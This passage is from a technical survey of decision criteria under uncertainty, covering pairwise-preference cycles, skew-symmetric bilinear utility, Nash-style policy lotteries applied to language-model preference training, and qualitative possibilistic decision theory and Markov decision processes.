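N beats N′ whenever it draws r₂, which has probability 0.51. N′ beats N″ whenever N″ draws r₄, which also has probability 0.51. N″ beats N if it draws r₁ (0.49), or if it draws r₄ while N draws r₅ (0.51 × 0.49, about 0.25), so it wins with probability about 0.74. Each policy is therefore more likely than not to lose to one of the other two. A planner willing to pay a little for each improvement could cycle through the three policies forever, paying at every switch.

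The cycle arises because the numeric value of each reward depends on the opposing policy. r₁ and r₂ are equally good against N′, because N′ always yields r₃ and both beat it. r₁ also always wins against N, but r₂ wins only when N draws r₅. Comparing every policy with the same benchmark would prevent the cycle, but the ranking would then depend on the benchmark. With evenly spaced rewards from 0 to 4, N″ averages 2.47, N′ 2 and N 1.53. The median ranks the three policies in the opposite order.

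Cycles need at least four levels. With three, multiplying out the margin shows that one policy beats another exactly when it has the higher value of

(1 − share of bottom rewards) / (1 + share of middle rewards)

This score is 0.8 for the risky policy and 0.5 for the safe one. Ranking policies by a single score can't produce a cycle, so the two-state example is too small to show the problem.

One way to avoid cycles is to rank fewer pairs. *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012) proposed a framework that needs only a partial order over policies. First-order stochastic dominance over histories gives such an order. It has no cycles, and it never contradicts the winning probability, because a policy that dominates another has a margin of at least zero over it. But dominance doesn't rank any pair among N, N′ and N″.

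### Skew-symmetric bilinear utility

Peter Fishburn developed a theory in the 1980s that allows cycles. It assigns a number φ(x, y) to every pair of outcomes, which measures how strongly a person prefers x to y. The function is skew-symmetric, meaning that φ(y, x) = −φ(x, y). It is also bilinear, so the strength of preference between two lotteries is the average over independent draws:

φ(p, q) = Σ p(x) q(y) φ(x, y)

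with the sum running over all pairs of outcomes. This is skew-symmetric bilinear (SSB) utility. If φ(x, y) = u(x) − u(y) for some utility function u, it reduces to expected utility. If φ(x, y) is 1 when x is better, −1 when y is better and 0 for a tie, it is the winning margin, which needs only an order.

Fishburn keeps von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity condition but gives up transitivity and independence. He replaces them with a symmetry condition on mixtures and a weaker condition, that someone who prefers a lottery to each of two others also prefers it to any mixture of the two.

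Gilbert (2017), in *Oracle-based Algorithms for Optimizing Sophisticated Decision Criteria*, illustrates the gain with a pattern that psychologists observed in the 1970s. A person prefers a 90 percent chance of 30 to a 30 percent chance of 100, yet considers the first lottery worth 25 for certain and the second worth 27. No utility function can reproduce this, because it would have to rank 25 above 27. Suitable values of φ can, but someone has to supply a cardinal number for each pair of outcomes. A planner with only ordinal information can use only the winning margin.

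### A lottery that no policy beats

When there is a cycle, a lottery over policies can be unbeaten even though no single policy is. To see this, suppose two players each choose a policy from the same set, and each player's payoff is the margin of her policy over the other's. This game is zero-sum and symmetric, so by von Neumann's minimax theorem it has a solution in which both players use the same lottery π\* and φ(π\*, π) ≥ 0 for every policy π.

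In Weng's cycle, the margins are 0.02 for N over N′, 0.02 for N′ over N″ and 0.48 for N″ over N. Let a, b and c be the weights of N, N′ and N″ in the lottery. It has to tie with each of the three policies:

- against N: 0.48c − 0.02b = 0
- against N′: 0.02a − 0.02c = 0
- against N″: 0.02b − 0.48a = 0

So a = c and b = 24c, and the weights are about 4, 92 and 4 percent. In a cycle of three, each policy's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two. N′ gets nearly all the weight because N″ beats N by so much.

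Gilbert does the same calculation for three dice. Die A has one 1 and five 4s, die B has five 3s and one 6, and die C has three 2s and three 5s. A beats B with probability 25/36, while B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 21/36. The unbeaten strategy is to roll A, B or C with probabilities 3/13, 3/13 and 7/13.

### Computing the lottery

An MDP usually has too many deterministic policies to list their margins in a table. *Solving MDPs with Skew Symmetric Bilinear Utility Functions* (Gilbert, Spanjaard and colleagues, 2015) proposes a method that adds policies one at a time for MDPs with a fixed number of steps.

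The method works because finding the best reply to a fixed opponent is an ordinary planning problem. The reward for each final outcome x is its margin against the opponent, which is the chance that the opponent does worse than x minus the chance that the opponent does better. This is the reference point criterion with the opponent as the benchmark. If outcomes are sums of rewards, the state must also record the total so far, as in planning for quantiles.

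The planner starts with any policy and finds the best reply to it. She then solves the small game between the policies collected so far, finds the best reply to that solution, adds it to the collection and repeats. She stops when the best reply no longer has a positive margin.

Suppose she starts with N in Weng's example. The best reply is N″, which wins the game between the two outright. The best reply to N″ is N′. The solution to the game among all three is the 4, 92, 4 lottery. No policy beats this lottery, so she stops.

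The planner can carry out the lottery by drawing one policy at the start and following it throughout, or by randomizing at each step. With the dice, she can choose A with probability 3/13, and otherwise choose B with probability 3/10 or C with probability 7/10. For any lottery over policies, some step-by-step randomization produces the same distribution of final outcomes.

Randomizing also makes the computation easier. Gilbert and Spanjaard (2017), in *Complexity of Solving Decision Trees with Skew-Symmetric Bilinear Utility*, look for the plan in a decision tree that loses by the smallest possible margin to its strongest rival. They show that finding it takes polynomial time if the planner may randomize, but is NP-hard otherwise. Under weighted expected utility, however, which scores each lottery by a ratio of two averages, some deterministic plan is always optimal and can be found in polynomial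 time. The score for three reward levels is of this type.

Gilbert tested the method on two models of *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?*. The policy with the highest expected winnings saves all its lifelines for the ninth question and later. The unbeaten lottery mixes three policies, with probabilities of 0.07, 0.39 and 0.54. All three use their first lifeline on the fourth question and the next on the fifth, which helps secure a modest sum.

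In the simpler model, the lottery did strictly better than the expected-value policy 44 percent of the time and worse 25 percent of the time. In the more detailed model, which represents how unsure the contestant is, the figures were 48 and 30 percent. The expected-value policy still had the higher average, because it sometimes won much more. For the detailed model, the method finished in eight rounds. It took 9 seconds, compared with 7.6 seconds for maximizing the expected value. A cancer treatment problem with about 5,000 states took two minutes, and some randomly generated grid problems took half an hour.

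### Learning from play

This method needs the transition probabilities and has to store every policy in the mixture. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning with Skew-Symmetric Bilinear Utilities* (Gilbert, Zanuttini and colleagues, 2016) removed both requirements with a version of fictitious play, an old procedure in which a player repeatedly makes the best reply to the opponent's average past behavior.

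Here the program compares each episode with its own past episodes, recording only how often they ended in each final state. When an episode ends, the program uses the margin of that final state against the record as the reward, improves its policy by Q-learning, and then updates the record. The record changes more slowly than the Q-values, so the program has time to adapt to each change in the rewards.

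Suppose the program in the dice example has rolled only B so far. The best reply is A, so it starts rolling A. As A becomes more common in the record, C becomes the best reply, and later B again. The program never settles on one die, but the frequencies spiral toward 3/13, 3/13 and 7/13.

Gilbert and colleagues prove that the margin by which the best reply beats the record falls to zero. To explore, the program also plays a fraction of its episodes at random and leaves them out of the record. Its actual behavior includes those episodes, so it gets only within a chosen distance of the unbeaten strategy.

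One of their four experiments was a car race against the clock. Driving faster shortens the time but makes the car more likely to leave the track and be eliminated. Any finish beats an elimination, and a faster finish beats a slower one. Ordinary Q-learning needs a number for the elimination penalty, so they tried three values, with a penalty of 1 for each unit of time. The last three columns of the table show how often the pairwise program beat, tied with and lost to the ordinary program trained with each value, averaged over 20 runs.

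| Program | Eliminated | Average time when finishing | Pairwise wins | Ties | Pairwise loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 41% | 5.29 | | | |
| Q-learning, penalty 10 | 48% | 4.34 | 37% | 27% | 36% |
| Q-learning, penalty 25 | 31% | 7.14 | 48% | 18% | 34% |
| Q-learning, penalty 40 | 26% | 9.09 | 54% | 12% | 34% |

The pairwise program did at least as well as all three without tuning, though it beat the program with a penalty of 10 by only one percentage point. It was eliminated in 41 percent of its races, because a driver who only wants to win loses no more by crashing than by finishing behind. That criterion suits a race, but a delivery company would want a different one.

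### The same game in language-model training

Fitting a reward model to people's comparisons of answers requires assuming that every answer has a score. Comparisons that form a cycle don't fit this assumption, and they can arise even if every person is consistent. Suppose a third of users rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Because the data are symmetric, a fitted reward model gives all three answers the same score. A language model that always gives answer A then earns the maximum reward, although two-thirds of users prefer C to A. The only strategy that no other strategy beats gives each answer a third of the time.

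In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) train a model to estimate how likely people are to prefer one answer to another, then look for a policy that no other policy beats. A language model that trains against itself can cycle like the dice player, so that only the average of its past versions converges. Storing that average is impractical for a large model. Their algorithm instead trains each new version against a blend of the current policy and the initial model. In theory, the latest version then converges without averaging, but to the solution of a modified game that penalizes moving away from the initial model. They demonstrated the method on text summarization.

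Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sample several attempts from the current policy and score each by the share of the others it beats. This is the win-rate reward described earlier, except that the benchmark changes with the policy. On simulated control tasks, their method needed fewer comparisons than training with a reward model and coped with noisy and cyclic preferences.

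It is less clear how often cycles matter in practice. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model can represent the majority's preferences only if they contain no cycle, and that, if preferences are random in a certain sense, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. The unbeaten strategy mixes answers exactly when no answer beats all the others by a majority. Liu and colleagues welcome this mixing because it keeps answers that only a minority prefers.

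Their conclusion about how common cycles are depends on the random model. In an extreme version, where a coin toss decides each comparison, the chance that one of ten answers beats all the others is only 2 percent. But real answers also differ in quality. If nine of the ten contain a mistake that most people notice, the tenth will probably win every comparison.

### Randomizing when the policy runs only once

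A language model answers many people and usually samples its words at random, so randomizing over answers changes little about how it works. Someone who will run a policy only once may be less willing to choose it at random. Gilbert suspects that decision makers may refuse randomized strategies, so he also studies the harder deterministic problem.

One reason to refuse the lottery is that it selects a single policy, which another policy beats. If the 4, 92, 4 lottery selects N, the planner has a reason to switch to N″, which would beat it by 74 to 26. To keep to the lottery she has to be resolute, like the quantile planner who must turn down a second gamble. Another reason is that the lottery protects her against an opponent who knows her strategy and chooses the best reply. A dice player may face such an opponent, but a robot crossing dangerous terrain doesn't.

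A defender of the lottery can answer that policies are already lotteries. Someone willing to run N accepts a 49 percent chance of the worst reward, so she can't object to chance itself. The mixture is another distribution over outcomes, and she can compare it with the others before the draw.

The distribution may still be a poor choice. Compared with N′, which always earns the third level, the mixture adds a 1.9 percent chance each of r₁ and r₅, and similar chances of r₂ and r₄. In return, the planner avoids a 51 to 49 disadvantage against N. If r₅ is a death, few people would accept this trade, but the criterion can't reflect that because it counts every loss the same.

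Without randomizing, she could choose a policy whose worst defeat is as narrow as possible. Both N′ and N″ lose by at most 51 to 49, so she gives up almost nothing by always running N′. But in the example with three groups of users, every answer loses to another by two to one, so not randomizing is a much greater disadvantage there.

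## Qualitative criteria for a single decision

The criteria described so far all use the probability of each outcome, even when the outcomes are only ranked. Often a planner can only rank the likelihoods too. A doctor may think a fever is more likely to come from an infection than from a tumour without being able to say how much more likely. In 1995 the computer scientists Didier Dubois and Henri Prade proposed criteria for this situation that compare grades without adding or multiplying them.

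These criteria apply to a single decision, where a state is a way the world may turn out to be, not a stage of a process. An act is an option, described by the outcome it gives in each state.

### Possibility in place of probability

A possibility distribution π gives every state a grade on an ordered scale, here 0 to 4. Grade 4 means that there is no evidence against the state, and grade 0 means that the state is impossible. At least one state must have grade 4, because one of the states must be the actual one.

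These grades give two measures of an event A. The possibility Π(A) is the grade of the most possible state in A. The necessity N(A) is 4 − Π(not A), so an event is certain to the extent that its opposite is impossible. The subtraction only reverses the order of the grades and does not treat them as quantities. *On the Complexity of Decision Making in Possibilistic Decision Trees* (Fargier, Ben Amor and Guezguez, 2011) defines both measures on a scale from 0 to 1.

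Suppose someone is choosing a route to a meeting. A clear road has possibility 4 and a traffic jam has possibility 2, so the clear road has necessity 2 and the jam has necessity 0. The probabilities of an event and its opposite must sum to 1, but their possibilities can both be 4. Someone who knows nothing gives grade 4 to every state. With probabilities, she would have to spread her belief evenly, and the result would depend on how she had divided up the states.

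Possibility grades do not distinguish a coin known to be fair from a coin about which nothing is known, since both get 4 for heads and 4 for tails. An operation with fifty rare complications is also no more dangerous under these grades than an operation with one of them, because the possibility that at least one of several events happens is the largest of their grades.

### Pessimistic and optimistic utility

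Let u be the grade of an outcome, on the same scale from 0 to 4. The pessimistic utility of an act f is

U⁻(f) = min over s of max(4 − π(s), u(f(s)))

and its optimistic utility is

U⁺(f) = max over s of min(π(s), u(f(s)))

The pessimistic formula raises any outcome below 4 − π(s) to that value, then takes the worst outcome across states. This floor is 0 in a fully possible state, which leaves the outcome unchanged, and 4 in an impossible state, which prevents the outcome from lowering the result. The optimistic formula caps each outcome at the possibility of its state, then takes the best.

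If every state is fully possible, the two formulas give the worst case and the best case. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed the worst-case rule. The pessimistic utility is a graded version of this rule, in which bad outcomes matter less when they are less possible.

The table applies both criteria to three ways of travelling to the meeting. An outcome of 4 means arriving on time and 0 means missing the meeting.

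| Route | Clear road (possibility 4) | Traffic jam (possibility 2) | Pessimistic utility | Optimistic utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| City centre | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Train | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The floor for a jam is 2, so the motorway's 1 and the city centre's 0 both count as 2. An optimist rules out the train, and a pessimist is indifferent between all three options. Fargier and colleagues remark that the pessimistic version is more popular because people are more often cautious than adventurous.

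Suppose the outcome in the two-state example is a single reward, and the bottom, middle and top rewards have grades 0, m and 4. Under the risky policy, the top reward has possibility 4 and the bottom reward has possibility p. The safe policy has utility m under both formulas. The risky policy has an optimistic utility of 4, so an optimist always chooses it. Its pessimistic utility is 4 − p, so a pessimist chooses it if 4 − p is greater than m. This resembles the condition for expected rewards, with the grade 4 − p in place of the threshold of 0.8.

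### Sugeno integrals

Dubois, Prade and Sabbadin (1998), in *Qualitative Decision Theory with Sugeno Integrals*, place both formulas in a larger family. Let σ be any measure of likelihood that never falls when an event gains states. The Sugeno integral of an act is

max over grades λ of min(λ, σ(the outcome is at least λ))

With necessity as σ this is the pessimistic utility, and with possibility it is the optimistic one.

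Expected utility can be written in a similar form, as the sum over the gaps between levels used earlier to explain why dominance works. The Sugeno integral replaces the product in that formula with a minimum and the sum with a maximum.

For the motorway, an outcome of at least 1 has necessity 4, at least 2 has necessity 2, at least 3 has necessity 2, and an outcome of 4 has necessity 0. The minimums of each level and its necessity are 1, 2, 2 and 0, and the largest is 2, as in the table.

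The same value, 2, is also the median of the five grades 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and the four necessities 4, 2, 2, 0 taken together. As with quantiles, only the order of the grades matters.

For an act with two possible outcomes, the integral is the median of the two outcomes and the confidence in the better one. A driver who is very sure of a clear road values the motorway at 3, as if the road were certain to be clear. If she has no confidence in a clear road, she values the motorway at 1, as if the jam were certain. For confidence levels in between, the value equals her degree of confidence. Expected utility would always lie between the two outcomes and would change whenever either outcome changed.

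### The drowning effect

The motorway is as good as the city centre when the road is clear and better in a jam, yet both formulas rate the two routes equally. This happens because one state determines the score, and differences in other states don't change it. Researchers call this the drowning effect. The pessimistic formula never ranks a dominated act above the act that dominates it, but it can tie them, so a planner who breaks ties at random may choose the worse route.

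Such ties are common. With five grades and these two states, 11 of the 25 possible acts have a pessimistic utility of 2. The plain worst-case rule has the same defect, since it ties an act that gives the worst outcome in every state with an act that gives the worst outcome in one state and the best outcome in all the others.

Numeric utilities would separate the city centre from the other two routes. For possibilistic likelihoods and numeric utilities, Fargier and colleagues describe a criterion called the Choquet integral. It adds up the gaps between utility levels, each multiplied by the necessity of reaching at least the upper level. Reading the grades as numbers and a necessity of 2 out of 4 as 0.5 gives the motorway and the train 2 and the city centre 1.5. But the tie between the motorway and the train depends on the spacing of the grades, which an ordinal scale doesn't fix.

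### Axioms in the style of von Neumann and Morgenstern

Dubois and Prade, with Lluís Godo and Adriana Zapico, justified the two criteria by axioms on preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a possibility distribution over outcomes. Giang and Shenoy (2001) review the axioms in *A Comparison of Axiomatic Approaches to Qualitative Decision Making Using Possibility Theory*.

For the pessimistic criterion, the ranking of lotteries must be complete and transitive, and equally good lotteries must be interchangeable inside a larger one. Every lottery must be as good as one in which the best outcome is fully possible and the worst is possible to some degree. Under the remaining axiom, uncertainty aversion, a lottery can't become better when some outcomes become more possible and none becomes less so. For the optimistic criterion, a lottery can't become worse under the same change, and the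 comparison lotteries are those in which the worst outcome is fully possible and the best is possible to some degree.

Giang and Shenoy object to uncertainty aversion because it ranks the worst outcome for certain at least as high as a lottery in which the best and worst outcomes are both fully possible. The pessimistic formula scores both at 0. They also object that the optimistic formula gives this lottery the same score as the best outcome for certain, even though the lottery may well end in the worst. Finally, they argue that a person's caution should not determine which theory she uses. In ordinary expected utility, cautious and bold people use the same theory with different utilities, whereas here each attitude has its own theory, so a person who is unsure which attitude she has doesn't know which theory to use.

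An alternative criterion gives each outcome a pair of grades (λ, μ) on a possibility scale from 0 to 4, meaning that the outcome is as good as a lottery in which the best outcome has possibility λ and the worst has possibility μ. At least one of the two grades must be 4. The pairs are totally ordered from (0, 4), the worst outcome for certain, through (4, 4) to (4, 0), the best for certain, so five grades of possibility give nine grades of utility. To evaluate a lottery, the planner computes each entry of its pair separately, taking the minimum of each outcome's possibility and that outcome's entry, and then the maximum of these minimums over all outcomes.

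In the two-state example, the risky policy gets (4, p). If the middle reward is worth (4, 3), the planner takes the risky policy if p is below 3. If the middle reward is worth only (1, 4), she takes the risky policy whatever p is. The pessimistic criterion is the special case in which every outcome's first grade is 4, and the optimistic criterion is the special case in which every outcome's second grade is 4.

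Weng (2005), in *Qualitative Decision Making Under Possibilistic Uncertainty*, derives Giang and Shenoy's criterion from a complete and transitive ranking, a condition that excludes trivial cases, continuity, and weak independence, which says that replacing part of a lottery with something better never makes the whole worse. He notes that the same axioms would lead to expected utility if the lotteries used probabilities. The two criteria therefore differ because possibilistic lotteries combine differently from probabilistic ones. In a possibilistic lottery, an outcome that requires two chance events is as possible as the less possible event, and an outcome with several routes to it is as possible as its most possible route.

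### Axioms in the style of Savage

Savage derived a person's probabilities and utilities from her ranking of acts. His central axiom is the sure-thing principle: if two acts give the same outcomes in some states, the preference between them doesn't depend on what those outcomes are. The pessimistic criterion violates this principle. Suppose one act gives 3 on a clear road and another gives 2, and both give 4 in a jam. Their pessimistic utilities are 3 and 2. If they both give 0 in a jam instead, their pessimistic utilities are both 2, and the preference disappears. With other Sugeno integrals, the preference can reverse.

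Dubois, Prade and Sabbadin replace the principle with axioms about limiting outcomes from above or below. Under one of them, if an act g and a guaranteed outcome y are both better than an act f, then g must still be better than f when it is capped so that it never gives more than y. Expected utility violates this axiom. Suppose g gives 1,000 with probability 0.93 and 2 otherwise, while f gives 3 with probability 0.93 and 100 otherwise. Their averages are 930.14 and 9.79, so g and a guaranteed 10 are both better than f. But g capped at 10 averages only 9.44, which is worse than f.

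The matching axiom for raising bad outcomes says that if f is better than both g and getting y for certain, f stays better when every outcome of g below y is raised to y. A Sugeno integral represents a person's preferences exactly when they satisfy these axioms, form a complete ranking and meet two mild conditions. The axioms suit someone who either counts on an event or doesn't. Dubois, Prade and Sabbadin give the example of a raffle whose prize changes from a seaside holiday to a less attractive one in the mountains. A person who follows the axioms either doesn't mind, because she never expected to win, or values the ticket exactly as much as the mountain holiday.

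The pessimistic formula needs one more axiom. If changing an act's outcomes outside an event A improves the act, then making the change inside A instead does not. A pessimist judges an act by its weakest point, which lies either inside A or outside it, so only a change on that side can help. This is harder to accept when two disasters are equally bad and both fully possible, because insuring against one is worth nothing to the pessimist unless she can also insure against the other.

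Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz took the same approach to the plain worst-case rule in the 1990s, asking which patterns of choice an observer could explain by it. One condition is that if a person picks an act when she knows that the state is in one set, and also when she knows that it is in another, she must pick it when she knows only that the state is in at least one of the two. An expected-utility maximizer can violate this if the sets overlap. Suppose there are three equally likely states, and an act's utility is 5 higher than its rival's in the second state and 3 lower in the first and third. The maximizer picks the act if she knows that the state is one of the first two, or one of the last two, but picks the rival if all three are possible.

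### A common scale for likelihood and value

The formulas compare 4 − π(s), a degree of certainty, with u(f(s)), the grade of an outcome, so they assume that both lie on one scale. This assumption is called commensurability. *Qualitative Models for Decision Under Uncertainty without the Commensurability Assumption* (Fargier and Perny, 1999) shows what it adds to the separate rankings of states and outcomes.

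Their example has four outcomes and two states, with possibilities 1 and 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The first act gives the best outcome in the more plausible state and the worst in the other. The second act gives the second-best and third-best outcomes, respectively. The floor in the less plausible state is 0.5. If the outcomes have grades 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, all below the floor, only the more plausible state matters, and the first act scores higher, 0.4 to 0.3. If the grades are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, all above the floor, the criterion becomes the plain worst case, and the second act scores higher, 0.7 to 0.6. Both sets of grades respect the rankings of the outcomes and the states.

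The planner must therefore specify more than a ranking of outcomes and a ranking of states by plausibility, but less than a designer who assigns numbers. In the two-state example, she only has to say whether the middle reward ranks above or below her confidence in avoiding the bottom one. She can answer by choosing between the middle reward for certain and the risky policy, but the criterion was supposed to help her make that choice. The assumption is useful when a few such answers settle many other decisions.

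A person who can rank all conceivable acts, as Savage requires, has already made these comparisons, because those acts include both bets on events and outcomes received for certain. Commensurability therefore follows from the axioms and is easy to overlook.

### Without a common scale

A planner without a common scale can compare two acts state by state. Under the lifting rule, also known as likely dominance, she prefers f to g if the set of states where f is at least as good as g is more plausible than the set where g is at least as good as f. This resembles the winning probability, except that the acts are compared in the same state instead of on independent draws.

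In the route example, the motorway beats the train because it is better on a clear road, and a clear road is more plausible than a jam. The city centre also beats the train, even though a jam would then mean missing the meeting, because the comparison does not depend on how bad that outcome is.

When it uses probabilities, the rule can produce cycles, as the winning probability can. In an example from Fargier and Perny, the rankings of three acts in three equally likely states match the three user groups' rankings of their answers, so each act loses to another in two of the three states. If the states instead have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, there is no cycle, because the first state is more probable than the other two combined and the second is more probable than the third.

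Fargier and Perny prove that this pattern is general. They assume that a preference between two acts depends only on which act is better in each state, that outcomes have the same order in every state, that at least three outcomes differ in value, and that strict preferences are transitive. Exactly one group of states is then dominant. If an act is better in every state of the group, it is preferred, whatever the outcomes in the other states. If each act is better in at least one state of the group, neither is strictly preferred.

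When all states are equally plausible, the planner can prefer one act to another only if it does at least as well in every state. When one state is more plausible than all the others, her preference depends on that state alone. If she also requires every pair of acts to be comparable and indifference to be transitive, no two states can be equally plausible unless they are impossible, and her preference between two acts depends on the most plausible state in which they differ. This result resembles Kenneth Arrow's theorem on voting, with states in place of voters and the decisive state in place of the dictator.

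*Qualitative Decision Theory with preference relations and comparative uncertainty* (Dubois, Fargier and Perny, 2003) adds two postulates, unanimity and anonymity, and shows that the relative likelihood of events must then come from a necessity measure, unique except for relabelling its grades. Ranking without a common scale therefore leads to possibility theory and excludes most probabilities. *Qualitative decision rules under uncertainty* (Dubois and Fargier) concludes that a planner's rule is either indecisive or so adventurous that it follows the most plausible states if she has no common scale, and too coarse if she has one.

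Fargier and Perny suggest avoiding cycles by bringing back the reference point. The planner names an outcome she would accept in each state and prefers the act that reaches it in the more plausible set of states. Each act's set of states does not depend on the act it is compared with, so the preferences have no cycles. In the route example, the rule selects the train for a target of 2, which the train always reaches, and either of the other two routes for a target of 3. As before, the difficulty is choosing the target.

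### Breaking the ties

If the planner keeps the common scale, the simplest way to try to compensate for its coarseness is to break ties in pessimistic utility by comparing optimistic utility. This ranks the train last but still leaves the motorway and the city centre tied.

*Refinements of the maximin approach to decision-making in fuzzy environment*, by Dubois, Fargier and Prade (1996), had already proposed two rules that refine the worst-case criterion. The first ignores the cases where two options score the same and compares their worst remaining scores. The second, called leximin, compares the worst scores, then the second-worst, and so on. Neither rule separates the two roads if the planner applies it after raising the scores to the floor. Raising them removes the difference between the roads in a jam, so both score 3 when the road is clear and 2 when it is jammed.

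Fargier and Sabbadin (2003), in *Qualitative Decision Under Uncertainty*, use lexicographic comparisons at both levels. For the pessimist, each state keeps both its floor and its outcome, with the larger of the two first:

| Route | Clear road | Traffic jam |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway | (3, 0) | (2, 1) |
| City centre | (3, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Train | (2, 0) | (2, 2) |

The planner compares two pairs by their first entries and, if these are equal, by their second. She then ranks the routes by their worst pairs, which are (2, 1) for the motorway and (2, 0) for both of the others, so the motorway comes first. To break the tie between the other two, she compares their remaining pairs and ranks the city centre, with (3, 0), above the train, with (2, 2). The refined order never contradicts a strict preference of the original formula, and it satisfies dominance.

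Weng refines Giang and Shenoy's pairs, which are also coarse. In his example with 5 outcomes and 11 grades of possibility, their criterion takes only 21 values across 61,051 different lotteries. It ranks getting the second-best outcome for certain equal to a lottery in which the best and second-best outcomes are equally possible. Weng keeps the whole list of grades along every route to the best and the worst outcome, instead of only the deciding grade, and compares the lists lexicographically, which ranks the lottery above the certain outcome.

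Keeping the lists also lets a criterion take second chances into account. Suppose two lotteries each make the best outcome fully possible and include an event of possibility 0.1. In the first lottery, this event leads straight to the worst outcome. In the second, it leads to a new draw in which the best outcome is fully possible and the worst has possibility 0.5. The usual rule reduces both lotteries to a possibility of 0.1 for the worst outcome, but Weng's criterion prefers the second. However, breaking such ties makes the ranking depend on attitude to uncertainty again. The pessimistic version prefers the middle outcome for certain to an even lottery over the second-best and second-worst outcomes, the optimistic version prefers the lottery, and a neutral version can't rank them.

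### Back to expected utility

Fargier and Sabbadin show that their refined criteria can be written as expected utilities in which both the probabilities and the utilities are extremely widely spaced. The following numbers work for the route example.

| Grade | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of a state | 0 | 0.0000001 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Optimist's utility | 0 | 0.0000001 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 1 |
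| Pessimist's utility | 0 | 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.9999999 | 1 |

A clear road has grade 4 and a jam has grade 2, so their weights are 1 and 0.001, which give probabilities of about 0.999 and 0.001. The pessimist's expected utility is 0.9999 for the motorway, 0.9990009 for the city centre and 0.999 for the train. The optimist ranks the routes in the same order, but her expected utility for the motorway is only about a ten-billionth higher than for the city centre. The numbers need to be this far apart so that smaller advantages can't add up to a larger one. Spacing them even more widely doesn't change the order.

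With these numbers, pessimism and optimism become ordinary risk aversion and risk seeking. The refinement itself resolves Giang and Shenoy's complaint that caution belongs in the utilities, not in the theory.

The result weakens the claim that qualitative criteria offer an alternative to expected utility for people who reject its axioms. Refining the criteria in this way, so that they respect dominance strictly, leads to choices that an expected-utility maximizer could also make. The refined versions are therefore no help to someone who rejects independence because of Allais's lotteries. The coarse versions do depart from expected utility, but largely by ranking as equal acts that any reasonable person would distinguish.

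A planner can still do without numbers in practice. She supplies two rankings on a common scale and compares grades. She does not have to choose the values in the table, because any sufficiently spaced set gives the same decision. This is an advantage over the designer, who had to put the middle reward above or below 0.8.

Grades of possibility can't describe ordinary odds. A decision maker who knows that three states have probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 must either call them equally possible or act as if each were many times more likely than the next. The grades fit a situation with a normal course of events and some exceptions, such as a clear road and an occasional jam. If a robot's chance of slipping on a patch of ground is known from experiments, using grades of possibility discards information that the criteria based on quantiles or winning probabilities would use.

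## Possibilistic Markov decision processes

The pessimistic and optimistic utilities rank options for a single decision. *Towards qualitative approaches to multi-stage decision making* (Sabbadin, Fargier and Lang, 1998) extends both criteria to a series of decisions in which the planner can only rank likelihoods. Its model is a Markov decision process in which possibility grades replace transition probabilities and satisfaction grades replace rewards.

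### Grading a history

Let π(s′ | s, a) be the possibility of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, on the scale from 0 to 4 used above. For every state and action, at least one next state has grade 4. Let u(s, a) be the grade of taking action a in state s. (Sabbadin and colleagues mostly grade states, but they note that actions can carry grades too.)

A history is as possible as its least possible step and as good as its worst grade. If π(h) and u(h) are these two minimums for a history h, the utilities of a policy are

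U⁻ = min over h of max(4 − π(h), u(h))

U⁺ = max over h of min(π(h), u(h))

These formulas are the single-decision ones applied to histories instead of states. They need no discount factor, because even an infinite history has a worst grade.

The planner doesn't have to list the histories. For the pessimist, the Bellman equation becomes

U⁻(s) = max over a of min{ u(s, a), min over s′ of max(4 − π(s′ | s, a), U⁻(s′)) }

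and for the optimist it becomes

U⁺(s) = max over a of min{ u(s, a), max over s′ of min(π(s′ | s, a), U⁺(s′)) }

The outer minimum does the work of adding the present reward to the future, and the inner formula does the work of the expectation.

In the two-state example, suppose the bottom, middle and top rewards have grades 0, 2 and 4, and both successors of the risky action are fully possible. Backward induction works from the last step to the first. State 2 always has value 0, because its only action earns the bottom reward. The table shows the values of the two actions in state 1.

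| Steps left | Pessimist, safe | Pessimist, risky | Optimist, safe | Optimist, risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 or more | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

With one step left, the risky action earns the top reward and the process ends before anything can go wrong. With more steps left, the pessimist compares the middle reward with the bottom one and chooses the safe action, while the optimist compares the top reward with the middle one and chooses the risky action. Any grade for the middle reward strictly between 0 and 4 gives the same choices, so it no longer matters whether it is above or below 0.8.

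The drawback is that each score depends on a single history. The optimistic criterion scores the risky policy by the history that never leaves state 1. With the original even odds, ten risky actions in a row would avoid state 2 with probability 1 in 1,024.

Lowering the grade of the bad move to 1 makes the risky policy worth 3 to the pessimist, so she now accepts it. The policy is worth 3 over two steps or a hundred, because a history with one rare event is as possible as a history with ten. If the true chance of the bad move is 1 percent each time, the probability of at least one bad move in a hundred risky actions is about 63 percent.

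### Why backward induction works

The recursion follows from the definition in two steps. Take a history that moves to s′ with grade π₁ and then continues along a path g. Its possibility is the smaller of π₁ and π(g), so its floor is the larger of 4 − π₁ and 4 − π(g). Leaving out the present grade for a moment, the history scores

max(4 − π₁, 4 − π(g), u(g))

which is the larger of 4 − π₁ and the score of g alone. The worst continuation therefore gives max(4 − π₁, U⁻(s′)). As for the present grade, every history shares it, and at least one history is fully possible and has a floor of 0. The present grade therefore caps the whole score, as the outer minimum in the recursion requires.

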